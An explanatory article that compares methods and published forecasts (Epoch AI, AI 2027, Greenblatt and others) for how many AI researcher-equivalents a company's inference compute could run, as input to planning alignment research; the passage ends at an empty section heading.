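# How much alignment research inference compute can buy

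## How a computing budget is converted into AI researchers

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they don't. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able or cheaper to run. Both kinds of researcher spend their days in much the same way, reading papers, writing code, running experiments on large numbers of chips and interpreting the results. AI systems have begun to do parts of this work. They already write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Once an AI system can do research on its own, a company can run many copies of it, and the size of the company's research staff then depends on how many chips it can spare. Forecasters' estimates of the size of that staff range from around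 a hundred thousand to hundreds of millions.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run trained AI models. Experiment compute is the computing power used for research experiments, such as training a small model to test a new method. Suppose an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through a task by itself) is studying why language models deceive their users. It needs inference compute to think and write code, and experiment compute to train and probe the models it studies.

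Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), which lets them add up fleets that mix many kinds of chip. One H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies the hardware and economics of AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. It adds that a company with one million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. OpenAI divided its 2025 capacity about evenly between research and inference, and the inference half served its roughly one billion users. AI researchers would also need inference compute, so a company that wants many of them has to take capacity from its customers or from its own experiments and training runs.

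Forecasters want a headcount because their models of technical progress treat research labor as an input. The usual unit is the researcher-equivalent, the AI labor that does as much work as one full-time human researcher. The exchange rate is the number of researcher-equivalents that a given amount of inference compute can supply, and it lets forecasters compare an AI workforce with the human one. Chan and colleagues, for example, think one leading company's chips could sustain "at least millions" of AI researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies now employ. Their estimate assumes that expert-level AI systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

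A company might have AI systems that can do research but still lack good methods for making the next generation safe. It would then have to decide how many chips to devote to alignment research and for how long. The exchange rate between compute and researchers affects that decision because it determines whether a few months of the effort would match the work of a modest team or exceed everything the field has produced so far.

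### Two forms of the conversion

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of about three-quarters of an English word. Most forecasters count AI labor in tokens, and their conversion is a single division:

researcher-equivalents = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed for one human workday of output

If a company's chips produce one trillion tokens a day, and its AI system uses two million tokens to do a researcher's daily work, the company has the equivalent of 500,000 researchers.

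Other forecasters work in money:

human-hours of work per hour = dollars of compute per hour ÷ compute cost of one human-hour of work

Chips run 24 hours a day and a person works eight, so the forecaster multiplies this result by three to get the number of full-time workers, or by about four if the chips also run on weekends.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the institute's publications. That is about $4.5 million an hour. No company would spend all of it on AI labor, but if one did, and an hour's worth of human research cost $10 in compute, the money would buy 450,000 human-hours every hour, the equivalent of about 1.4 million full-time researchers. At $119 per human-hour, it would buy the equivalent of about 110,000 researchers. The $119 figure is the hourly wage for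 human experts in *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. Raising the price of AI labor from $10 an hour to that wage therefore cuts the number of researchers by a factor of twelve.

The two forms are the same calculation, since multiplying both token counts in the first division by the compute cost of a token gives the second. A forecaster who counts tokens must guess how many a day's research takes, while one who counts dollars must guess how the cost of AI work compares with a wage. Counting dollars is the natural approach for those who expect the first AI researchers to be expensive.

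Tokens are also an imperfect unit because the amount of computing per token varies. A chip usually serves many requests together, which lowers the cost of each token. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), a paper on how to meter AI services, calculates that for one model on one chip, with 2,048 tokens of text in view, the cost of an output token falls by a factor of 22.5 as the number of requests rises from 1 to 70. Token counts also vary with language. The same content takes 7.65 times as many tokens in Tamil as in English with Llama-3's vocabulary, but only 1.47 times as many with Gemma-3's. Language matters little for AI research, which is mostly in English and code. For every programming language in the comparison, token counts varied between vocabularies by a factor of at most 1.21. The number of requests per chip does matter, because a company that wants quick answers from each AI researcher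 will put fewer of them on a chip and pay more per token.

### Copies, speed, quality and progress

A phrase like "a million AI researchers" can stand for several different quantities, and forecasts often slide from one to another.

The number of copies is how many instances of a model run at the same time, and speed is how fast each copy works compared with a human. Some forecasters state the two separately. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, projects that a leading company will run about one million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute. Others multiply the two into one figure. The token formula also combines them, because a thousand slow copies can produce as many tokens in a day as ten fast ones. The difference can matter a lot for research, because a long chain of dependent steps can't be divided among a thousand slow copies, but one fast copy can finish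 it in an afternoon.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, finds in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The agents take fewer actions, often writing in one go a program that a person would build up by trial and error, and many also write code faster.

A headcount calculated from tokens is meaningful only if an AI workday is about as good as a human one. Chan and colleagues write that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace a single genius. *TasteVal* plots the results of AI systems and human experts against their cost, counting model fees for the AI systems, wages for the humans, and $2.50 per hour of chip time for both. Unlike a headcount, this comparison shows whether AI systems or humans get better results for the same money.

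The final step is estimating progress, which is what forecasters ultimately care about. The progress multiplier is how many times faster research advances with AI labor than with human researchers alone. A company with a thousand times as many researchers will not have a multiplier of a thousand, because researchers duplicate each other's work, experiments need their own chips, long training runs take months regardless of who supervises them, and some tasks may resist automation. In a July 2026 report summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued that even millions of virtual researchers could be limited by how well anyone can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. A researcher-equivalent therefore measures research input, and estimating progress from it requires a second model with its own assumptions.

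### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI published a worked example of the token method, which Chan and colleagues later reused. The Epoch AI team asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy, using GPT-5, on tasks that AI could already perform. They had no access to OpenAI's internal figures, so they estimated nearly every input from press reports.

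Using reporting by The Information, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference rather than training or experiments. Chips in use fall well short of their theoretical maximum, and Epoch assumed that inference reaches 5% to 30% of it. This gave about 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) a day. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token. At two operations per parameter, a token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

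Epoch also estimated the same number from usage. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and its recent growth implied around 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus another quarter for developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, the total is about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

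As a check, the authors pointed to Google, whose models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day. This is a loose check, because two companies with equal token totals may be doing quite different amounts of work. A model processes both the text it reads and the text it writes, and in the published price lists that *Token-as-a-Utility* cites, an output token costs up to 25 times as much as an input token.

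Epoch estimated the number of tokens in a human workday from a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, because counting only the words an employee speaks or writes would miss most of the work. Over eight hours, this comes to around 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

Epoch did not trust this figure, because it treats a token of human thought and a token from GPT-5 as worth the same. So it also looked at how many tokens GPT-5 uses on real tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens on tasks that METR had measured as taking a skilled person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work therefore needs 0.8 to 8 million tokens. On this basis, OpenAI could run between 2.4 and 24 million AI workers.

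The combined estimate has a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It uses both approaches because the worth of a token depends so much on the task. In translation, for instance, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. Still, 7 million is near the middle of the METR-based range (on a logarithmic scale) and far below 80 million, so the observed token use on METR's tasks seems to mostly determine the median.

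Even the low end would be a large workforce compared with the one that builds AI today, if all of it worked on AI research. Epoch estimates that the leading AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. But 7 million is tiny compared with the world's working population, and Epoch concluded that a workforce of this size would be too small to cause explosive economic growth by itself.

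Epoch's figures also allow a calculation by price. At $10 per million output tokens, an hour of human work on METR's tasks costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for the same hour. If one H100e rents for $2.50 an hour, the rate in *TasteVal*, OpenAI's 480,000 H100e cost $1.2 million an hour. That buys 120,000 to 1.2 million human-hours of work every hour, equivalent to 360,000 to 3.6 million full-time workers. This is only about a seventh of what the token method gives for the same chips and tasks, because customers pay $10 per million tokens, while chip rental comes to about $1.50 per million if the fleet really produces 19 trillion tokens a day. A company with idle chips can price its AI labor at the lower figure, but one that turns customers away to make room for AI researchers gives up the higher figure, so the smaller workforce is a more accurate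 estimate of what its money buys.

### The comparison with the human brain

Some earlier forecasters estimated how much computing the human brain does and divided a company's compute by that amount, without counting tokens. Epoch AI worked through this method for comparison. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a common estimate for the brain, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would run about 100,000 brains. Epoch's own median estimate is 7 million workers.

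Part of the difference comes from how hours are counted. Epoch's version of the brain method allots compute for 24 hours of brain activity a day, although an employee works for eight of them. Allotting compute only for the workday raises the count to about 350,000.

The rest comes from the computation used per token. A person who thinks 380 words a minute processes about eight tokens a second, so at 10^15 FLOP per second the brain uses about 120 trillion operations per token. GPT-5 uses 0.1 to 0.6 trillion, based on Epoch's guess about its size. Preferring the brain-based count means believing that AI systems need about as many operations as brains do for equal work, but this has not been true on tasks where people have seen AI systems succeed. Epoch also notes that nobody knows the brain's true figure with any confidence. The brain-based method made more sense when no AI system could do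 an hour of skilled work and there was no token use to measure. It still has some value as a reminder that work AI cannot yet do could need much more computation than GPT-5 uses to debug a program.

### How many tokens an hour of research takes

Epoch's candidate estimates for the number of tokens in a human workday range from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of more than thirty. Forecasts of energy demand also depend on the number of tokens per unit of useful work, which the forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* calls a "currently poorly measured variable". METR's tasks are the best way to estimate it so far, but METR built them to measure something else.

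METR measures how difficult a task an AI agent can complete. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and has them attempt each task as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. Dividing the tokens an agent used by the time the humans took gives tokens per human-hour.

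Several features of this procedure push the headcount up. The hired professionals come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer, and METR says its times are therefore likely too long for someone who already knows the project. If an experienced team member would need twenty minutes for what took the contractor an hour, matching an hour of that person's work takes three times as many tokens, and Epoch's estimate falls from 2.4 to 24 million workers to 0.8 to 8 million. Failed attempts also use tokens. An agent that succeeds half the time uses about twice as many tokens per finished task as a single successful run does, not counting the work of checking which attempts succeeded. METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work, with precise instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially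 when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

Chan and colleagues applied the token formula again in September 2026, this time to AI researchers. They assumed OpenAI could generate 10^13 tokens a day, about half of Epoch's figure. They estimated the tokens in a workday from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR also draws on, where models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing daily capacity by tokens per workday gives 20 million researchers. They allowed for a factor of ten in either direction and reported a range of 2 million to 200 million.

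The paper's central figure is higher than Epoch's, despite a smaller supply of tokens, entirely because it uses a workday of 500,000 tokens, which is less than the lowest of Epoch's METR-based values. The workday is also the least certain number in the calculation. A model's output during an eight-hour run may not match what an expert achieves in eight hours. The paper assumes that it does, since its estimate is for future systems that work at expert level and cost no more to run than present ones. If expert-level research takes much longer chains of reasoning than the RE-Bench runs did, the number of AI researchers falls in proportion.

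### The restriction to tasks that AI can do

Epoch says its figure of 7 million applies only to tasks that AI systems can already perform, a condition that people who quote the number tend to omit. The figure does not mean that OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people, because current systems fail at many things that people do, however many tokens they use.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch's model of how AI automation affects the economy, separates the two questions using two terms from economics. The intensive margin is how many digital workers are available for the tasks that AI can do. The extensive margin is the share of all tasks that AI can do. Adding chips increases the intensive margin immediately, but in GATE the extensive margin also depends on the computing power used in training. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI covers only the intensive margin. A job that is nine-tenths automated may still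 need a human for the last tenth, however many digital workers are available for the rest.

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on how much of a research job AI systems can do. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But in results published in November, Epoch AI reported that none of the six models it tried on its own staff's work met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which held the top places on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Epoch's research is closer to economic analysis than to machine-learning experiments, so the test provides only limited evidence about how well the models would do research at an AI company.

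### Estimates since 2025

No report on Epoch's list of recent work in early December 2026 repeats the OpenAI calculation, but Epoch's newer hardware figures allow a crude update. Half of 1.74 million H100e is about 870,000, and scaling the 2025 estimate of 7 million digital workers in proportion gives about 13 million by the end of 2025. This holds GPT-5 and its token use fixed, though both the models and the length of the tasks that companies give them have changed since.

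In October 2026, Jason Li estimated for Epoch AI how many AI agents could run at once on all the AI chips shipped through 2027. The estimate is based on the chips' memory, because each running agent takes up some of it, rather than on how much arithmetic the chips can do. Epoch's summary gives a result of 33 to 171 million agents with leading models, or billions with efficient open ones. These figures count copies running on the whole world's supply of chips. To compare them with the 7 million figure, one would need to know how much work each agent does in a day and what share of the supply a single company holds.

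Li's later work casts some doubt on the H100e as a measure of AI labor. Running agents depends as much on fast memory and fast links between chips as on raw arithmetic, and in November 2026 he proposed an index that covers all three. By that index, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. A headcount estimate scaled up over that year by the growth in H100e would be about 43% too low by Li's index.

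## The case that AI researchers will be numerous from the start

Epoch AI's estimate starts from the chips that OpenAI has. An older argument for expecting a large AI workforce doesn't depend on any particular company. Training a leading AI model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. A company that has just trained the first AI system able to do research must therefore already control enough chips to run a great many copies. On this view, AI researchers would never be scarce.

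### From training compute to copies

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training data, compared with two for producing a token, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust each parameter. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

compute per token produced ≈ 2 × N

tokens that the training compute could produce ≈ 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

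Model size cancels out, because a larger model needs more compute to train and to run by the same factor. The result then depends on the amount of training data, and models train on far more text than any person thinks through. At Epoch's estimate of human thinking speed, a 40-year career comes to about 2.4 billion tokens. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion, or about 12,500 careers' worth.

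Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave an early version of the argument in the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He relied on a forecasting report which estimates that training a human-level AI system takes much more computing than running it. On those estimates, whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. Three hundred million copies running for a year do about 10^16 seconds of work, so the estimate implies that training takes about 10^16 times as much computing as one copy uses in a second.

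Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) models how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of all cognitive tasks to automating nearly all of them. Davidson calls a system that can do nearly all of them artificial general intelligence (AGI). His median guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations, when the largest training run so far had used about 3 × 10^24. Better algorithms would reduce the number needed. Even so, he expected the training run to be so large that a developer who had just finished it would be "not too far off" being able to run a billion AGIs. In his model, the number that could be run typically reached 10 billion within two years, partly because AI was rapidly improving both chips and software.

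Davidson also expected AI labor to be cheap. An Nvidia A100, the chip that preceded the H100, rented for about $1 an hour and performed about 10^14 operations per second. Ten would match the usual estimate for the brain, so an hour of brain-sized computing would cost about $10. He cautioned that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and that the first AI system able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, with the cost falling only later. If that is true of research, the first AI researchers could be few, whatever they cost to train.

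In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a figure of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

### How much the number depends on the training run

Karnofsky and Davidson got such large numbers because they expected human-level AI to need a very large training run. Davidson notes that if training takes little compute, there won't be enough compute to replace people at a task as soon as AI can do it.

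Later forecasters expected AI researchers to come from much smaller training runs. AI 2027, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. It projected a training run of about 2 × 10^28 operations by early 2027, for a model with 10 trillion parameters. The same amount of compute could generate 10^15 tokens with that model. At human thinking speed, that is about 10^14 seconds of thought, a hundredth of what Karnofsky's figure implies.

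The number of researchers this would supply again depends on the number of tokens in a workday. If a workday takes 500,000 tokens, as Chan and colleagues assumed, 10^15 tokens would supply 8 million researcher-years. If it takes 8 million tokens, the top of Epoch's range, they would supply 500,000 researcher-years. Chips may also do less useful arithmetic when they generate text than when they train models. AI 2027 assumes that the company's whole fleet averages 30% of its theoretical maximum. At 5%, Epoch's low estimate for inference, the lower figure would fall from 500,000 researcher-years to about 80,000.

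The training run in the scenario lasts about a year, so those chips could keep roughly 80,000 AI researchers working full-time over a similar period, about eight times the combined staff of the leading AI companies. Even on fairly unfavorable assumptions, then, the workforce would be large, though far smaller than hundreds of millions. The argument also requires the company to stop training and give all those chips to its AI researchers, which few forecasters expect.

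### Growth after the first generation

The size of the first generation would matter less if the workforce then grew quickly. Carl Shulman, whom Davidson credits with many of the core ideas in his report, explained why it might in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*. Research tends to get harder as a field advances, so the chip industry has needed more and more people to keep improving its products. But its demand for labor rose only 18-fold over a period in which computing power rose a millionfold.

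A millionfold increase in computing power is about 20 doublings, and an 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four, so each doubling of computing power required only about 16% more researchers. If computing power can run AI researchers, each doubling also doubles the research workforce. A small part of that increase meets the higher demand for labor, and the rest speeds up the next round of progress.

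Shulman's comparison assumes that labor is what limits progress and that AI workers can replace human ones. It also relies on the history of chips, but AI software research may get harder faster than chip research did. Still, the gap between 20 doublings and four is wide enough that the argument could hold even if the rate of return were considerably worse.

### AI 2027's calculation for early 2027

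Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast for AI 2027, calculated the number of copies from the memory of the chips that would run them. He counted only the chips that a company would choose to use for AI researchers, which makes his estimate more realistic than one that assumes all the training chips would run them.

Dean projected that the leading company would have an average of 7 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027 and would use 6% of them, about 400,000, to run AI researchers. He kept the share low because a larger workforce would leave too little compute for experiments. His forecast of the total looks reasonable so far, since Epoch's estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025 falls between his averages of 1 million for 2025 and 4 million for 2026.

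The next input is model size. Dean predicts that a training run about a thousand times larger than GPT-4's would produce a model with roughly 10 trillion active parameters, though he calls this prediction naive.

He then had to work out how many tokens 400,000 H100e could generate with such a model. To produce each token, a chip loads the model's parameters from memory into its processors, along with a record of the text so far, called the KV cache. Loading this data usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the speed of generation usually depends on the chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can load data.

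Dean assumed that the company would design its own chip for running models, with 100 times the arithmetic of an H100 and 200 times its bandwidth. Each chip would have 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory and could read 720 TB per second. The company's 400,000 H100e would equal 4,000 of these chips. This is a favorable assumption, since Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the arithmetic of an H100 but only 2.2 times its bandwidth. If the company's 400,000 H100e were B200s, it would have less than half the bandwidth that Dean assumed, and correspondingly less AI labor.

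### Trading copies for speed

A company can use the same chips to run many slow copies or a few fast ones. Dean worked through two extremes for a group of 1,000 chips.

To get as many copies as possible, the company puts one instance of the model on each chip. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 5 TB. Dean set aside another 1.8 TB for other purposes, which left 11 TB for the KV caches. He calculated that this was enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each, so the 1,000 chips could run 440,000 copies. To generate one token for every copy, a chip reads the 5 TB of parameters and the 11 TB of caches. At 720 TB per second, it can do this 45 times a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens per second.

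The company makes the copies fast by spreading each instance over ten chips and having it serve only ten copies. The ten chips read the parameters together and have little cache to load, so each copy writes 1,350 tokens per second. But the 1,000 chips now run only 1,000 copies.

The fast copies are 30 times as fast as the slow ones, but together they produce about 93% fewer tokens: 1.35 million per second instead of about 20 million. This is because copies on the same instance share its parameters, which the chips load once per round whether the instance is serving ten copies or 440. Serving only a few copies therefore wastes most of the bandwidth.

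In estimating that 440 copies fit on a chip, Dean also seems to have assumed, without saying so, that the model compresses its cache by a factor of ten. He allows 25 gigabytes of cache per copy, but with the dimensions he gives for the model (250 layers, and 50,000 values per token in each layer), an uncompressed cache would take up 250 gigabytes. Developers commonly build models with compressed caches, but without compression each chip would hold only 44 copies.

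For early 2027, Dean chose a point between the extremes, guessing that the company would value copies and speed about equally. This gave 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, which is consistent with his other inputs. If each instance runs on four chips and serves 300 copies, the chips read 12.5 TB per round and can do this about 230 times a second.

AI 2027 puts human thinking speed at 10 words per second. By that measure, a copy that writes 230 tokens per second thinks about 17 times as fast as a person, a figure Dean rounds to 20. His 300,000 copies would do as much thinking as 6 million people thinking around the clock.

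The token method gives similar numbers. The copies would produce about 6 trillion tokens a day. That is 12 million researcher-equivalents at 500,000 tokens per workday, or 750,000 to 7.5 million with Epoch's METR-based values. The copies-and-speed method assumes that one AI token is equivalent to one human token, an assumption Epoch distrusted. Its "20 times human speed" is therefore the speed at which a copy writes, and the speedup on research tasks may be smaller.

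### From early to late 2027

Dean projected the same quantities for each quarter of 2027. The last row of the table multiplies his copies by their speed.

| | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e running AI researchers | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Model size (parameters) | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
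| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Tokens per day, all copies | 6 trillion | 10 trillion | 16 trillion | 22 trillion |

The table's last column doesn't match the forecast's summary, which is where the earlier figure of a million copies at 50 times human speed came from. At 500 words per second each, those copies would produce about 58 trillion tokens a day. That is 2.6 times what the table implies, although both totals are based on 6% of the company's compute.

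The summary fits Dean's inputs better than the table does. Between the first and last quarters, the number of chips grows 2.5-fold and the model shrinks to a fifth of its size, so token output could rise up to 12.5-fold. It rises less than fourfold in the table and nearly tenfold in the summary.

Either way, much of the projected growth depends on the model getting smaller. Dean expected AI researchers to improve efficiency so much that a model with 2 trillion parameters would far surpass the 10-trillion-parameter model from the start of the year. Without a smaller model, the chips would supply 2.5 times as much labor. The late-2027 figures therefore assume that the early-2027 workforce succeeds at its research, so they are much weaker evidence that AI researchers will be numerous.

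### How many human coders a copy is worth

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027. AI 2027 equates them with 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million working at normal speed.

A chart in the scenario shows the 200,000 copies thinking at 30 times human speed. That is equivalent to 6 million copies at human speed, the same as Dean's 300,000 copies at 20 times, so the scenario seems to use a slightly faster point on the same trade-off between copies and speed. But the scenario counts the 200,000 copies as only 50,000 coders, which lowers the headcount from 6 million to 1.5 million.

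With Dean's 400,000 H100e and copies that work around the clock, this comes to about 11 full-time coders per H100e. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI is about 15 digital workers per H100e. The two rates are surprisingly close, given that Epoch counted ordinary workers on tasks GPT-5 could already do, while AI 2027 counted the best coders in the world. A much larger model would normally need more compute per unit of work, but AI 2027 also assumes better chips and a more capable model.

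The rate applies only to coding. Agent-3 is weaker at what AI 2027 calls research taste, the ability to decide what to study and which experiments to run, so OpenBrain keeps its human engineers to manage the copies. OpenBrain has the equivalent of 1.5 million top coders, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be with humans alone. AI 2027 attributes this to bottlenecks and to diminishing returns from additional coding.

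By September the company has 300,000 copies of a new model, Agent-4, running at about 50 times human speed, and the multiplier has risen to 50. The workforce, measured as copies times speed, has grown from 6 million to 15 million, a factor of 2.5, while the multiplier has grown by a factor of more than 12. Most of that difference comes from quality, since a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, whereas Agent-3 excelled mainly at coding. So even in a scenario that assumes abundant AI labor, improving the researchers matters more than adding more of them.

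### What the authors have changed since

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, described the team's later views in an interview on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, which appeared in August 2026 but was evidently recorded some months earlier. The change most directly relevant to the size of the workforce concerns a definition.

The original forecast predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder". Lifland explains this as an AI system that a company would value as much as 30 copies of each of its human coders, all working 30 times as fast. That amounts to 900 times the company's human coding labor, so a company could reach the milestone only if its AI coders were both skilled and extremely plentiful. The team now focuses on an "automated coder", which only has to be able to replace the company's existing coders. In principle, a company could reach this milestone with no more coding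 labor than it had before.

Lifland doesn't expect AI labor to be that scarce in practice. He thinks that by the time an AI system can fully replace human coders, it will probably be much better than them at most of their tasks and so greatly speed up their work. This is a prediction about how AI skills will develop, whereas the earlier milestone guaranteed abundant AI labor by definition.

The authors have also moved their forecasts later. By the time of the interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2028 to 2030. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, and he now gave 2032 for an automated coder, which is an easier milestone, though he thought recent progress might bring that date forward. One reason for the later dates was an error in the original model, which left out that software improvements get harder to find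 and so overestimated how much AI would speed up its own development.

If AI researchers arrive later, the first generation could be larger. Dean projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow by a factor of 2.25 per year, so a two-year delay at that rate would provide about five times as much computing to run them. But if they arrive late because they require a much larger model, each copy will need more computing. Lifland also expects the growth in computing to slow considerably in the 2030s.

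Another revision points to a smaller workforce. Dean assumed that by the end of 2027 each of the two or three largest AI developers would control 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power. Lifland says computing power has turned out to be less concentrated than the team expected. A company with half the projected share would run half as many copies, if it still used 6% of its chips to run them.

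Lifland offered no new estimate of the number of copies. He said that the team had finished most of the compute forecast early and used it in the scenario, and that adjusting those numbers generally wouldn't change the story by much. That makes sense because, in the scenario, the equivalent of 1.5 million top coders only quadruples the speed of progress, so halving their number should slow OpenBrain down by much less than half.

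## The case that the first AI researchers will be few and expensive

The argument from training compute works because running one copy of a model takes very little compute compared with training it. Since late 2024, though, developers have been getting better answers from their models by using more compute on each task, which researchers call inference scaling. A model can reason longer before it answers, or make many attempts and submit the best one. If companies first reach expert-level research this way, a single AI researcher could need hundreds of chips, and even a very large company could run only a modest number of them.

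### Buying skill with inference

An early example is o1, a model OpenAI trained to reason at length. Using 100 times as much compute per question raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, from about 20% to about 80%. The philosopher Toby Ord read these figures off OpenAI's chart and drew a pessimistic conclusion, to which Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

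Ord compared inference with reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. From OpenAI's chart, he estimated that o1 would have needed about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to improve by the same amount. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model, so Ord expected this kind of progress to bring a lasting cost. Epoch doubts the 10,000 figure because OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's horizontal axis and plotted only a few points. But it agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so inference is expensive for the hardest tasks a new model can do.

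The token method counts inference scaling as more tokens per workday. The training run in AI 2027 uses enough compute to supply 8 million researcher-years at 500,000 tokens per workday. If expert-level research took a thousand times as many tokens, the same compute would supply only 8,000 researcher-years.

Token use has already increased a thousandfold once. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times as many tokens as chat and ordinary code reasoning, according to Quartz (2026). An agent may run for hours and call the model dozens of times before it has a result. It also gets far more done than a chatbot does in one reply, so the number of tokens per unit of work rose by less than a factor of 1,000.

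### Greenblatt's calculation

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worked out what this could do to the headcount around the end of 2024, when OpenAI had just shown striking results from heavy inference spending with its o3 model. He had in mind the first AI systems that outperform top human experts at cognitive work such as AI research, at whatever cost. Karnofsky, Davidson and others had implied that a company could run tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents by then. Greenblatt got 20,000:

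researcher-equivalents = compute spending per hour ÷ (human cost per hour × cost of AI work relative to human work) × 4

$15 million ÷ ($300 × 10) × 4 = 20,000

The spending figure is a projection about three years ahead. OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. Greenblatt reasoned that leading companies' computing power was growing four- to fivefold a year, that better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1.5, and that spending was therefore tripling annually. Three triplings take $570,000 to about $15 million. The $300 is what an hour of a top expert's time might cost, equivalent to a salary of roughly $600,000. The final factor of four accounts for chips running around the clock, including weekends.

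Greenblatt simply assumed the remaining factor of ten, which puts the price of one human-hour of AI research at $3,000. He described the calculation as a low-effort illustration. Changing the factor of ten changes the answer proportionally. If AI researchers cost the same as people, there would be 200,000 of them, and at a hundredth of the human cost there would be 20 million.

A company may not want AI researchers at $3,000 an hour. Greenblatt pointed out that it might do better to spend less on each task and complete more of them. A company would pay ten times the human rate mainly for work that it couldn't hire enough people to do, or that people couldn't do fast enough.

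### The calculation with 2026 spending

Greenblatt's forecast of spending has held up well. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That is ten times what it spent in 2024, or slightly more than tripling each year on average. It comes to $5.7 million an hour, which would pay for about 7,600 researcher-equivalents if Greenblatt's other inputs are unchanged. Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of almost $40 billion, would pay for about 6,000.

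These numbers assume that an AI system with top experts' research skills is available today at ten times their cost, but no such system is known to exist. They also assume that the company spends its whole compute budget on running it, which no company would do. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If OpenAI divides its 2026 compute budget in the same proportions and spends all the inference money on AI researchers, it can run about 3,000 of them. If it spends 6% of the whole budget on them, the share forecast in AI 2027, it can run about 460. By comparison, leading AI companies already employ thousands of people.

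Greenblatt's $15 million an hour is $131 billion a year. OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on computing for AI research alone in 2028, according to OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*, so one company could plausibly reach his figure in 2027 or 2028. The original 20,000 is a fair reading of his assumptions for those years if the company uses all its computing to run AI researchers.

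### How long the scarcity would last

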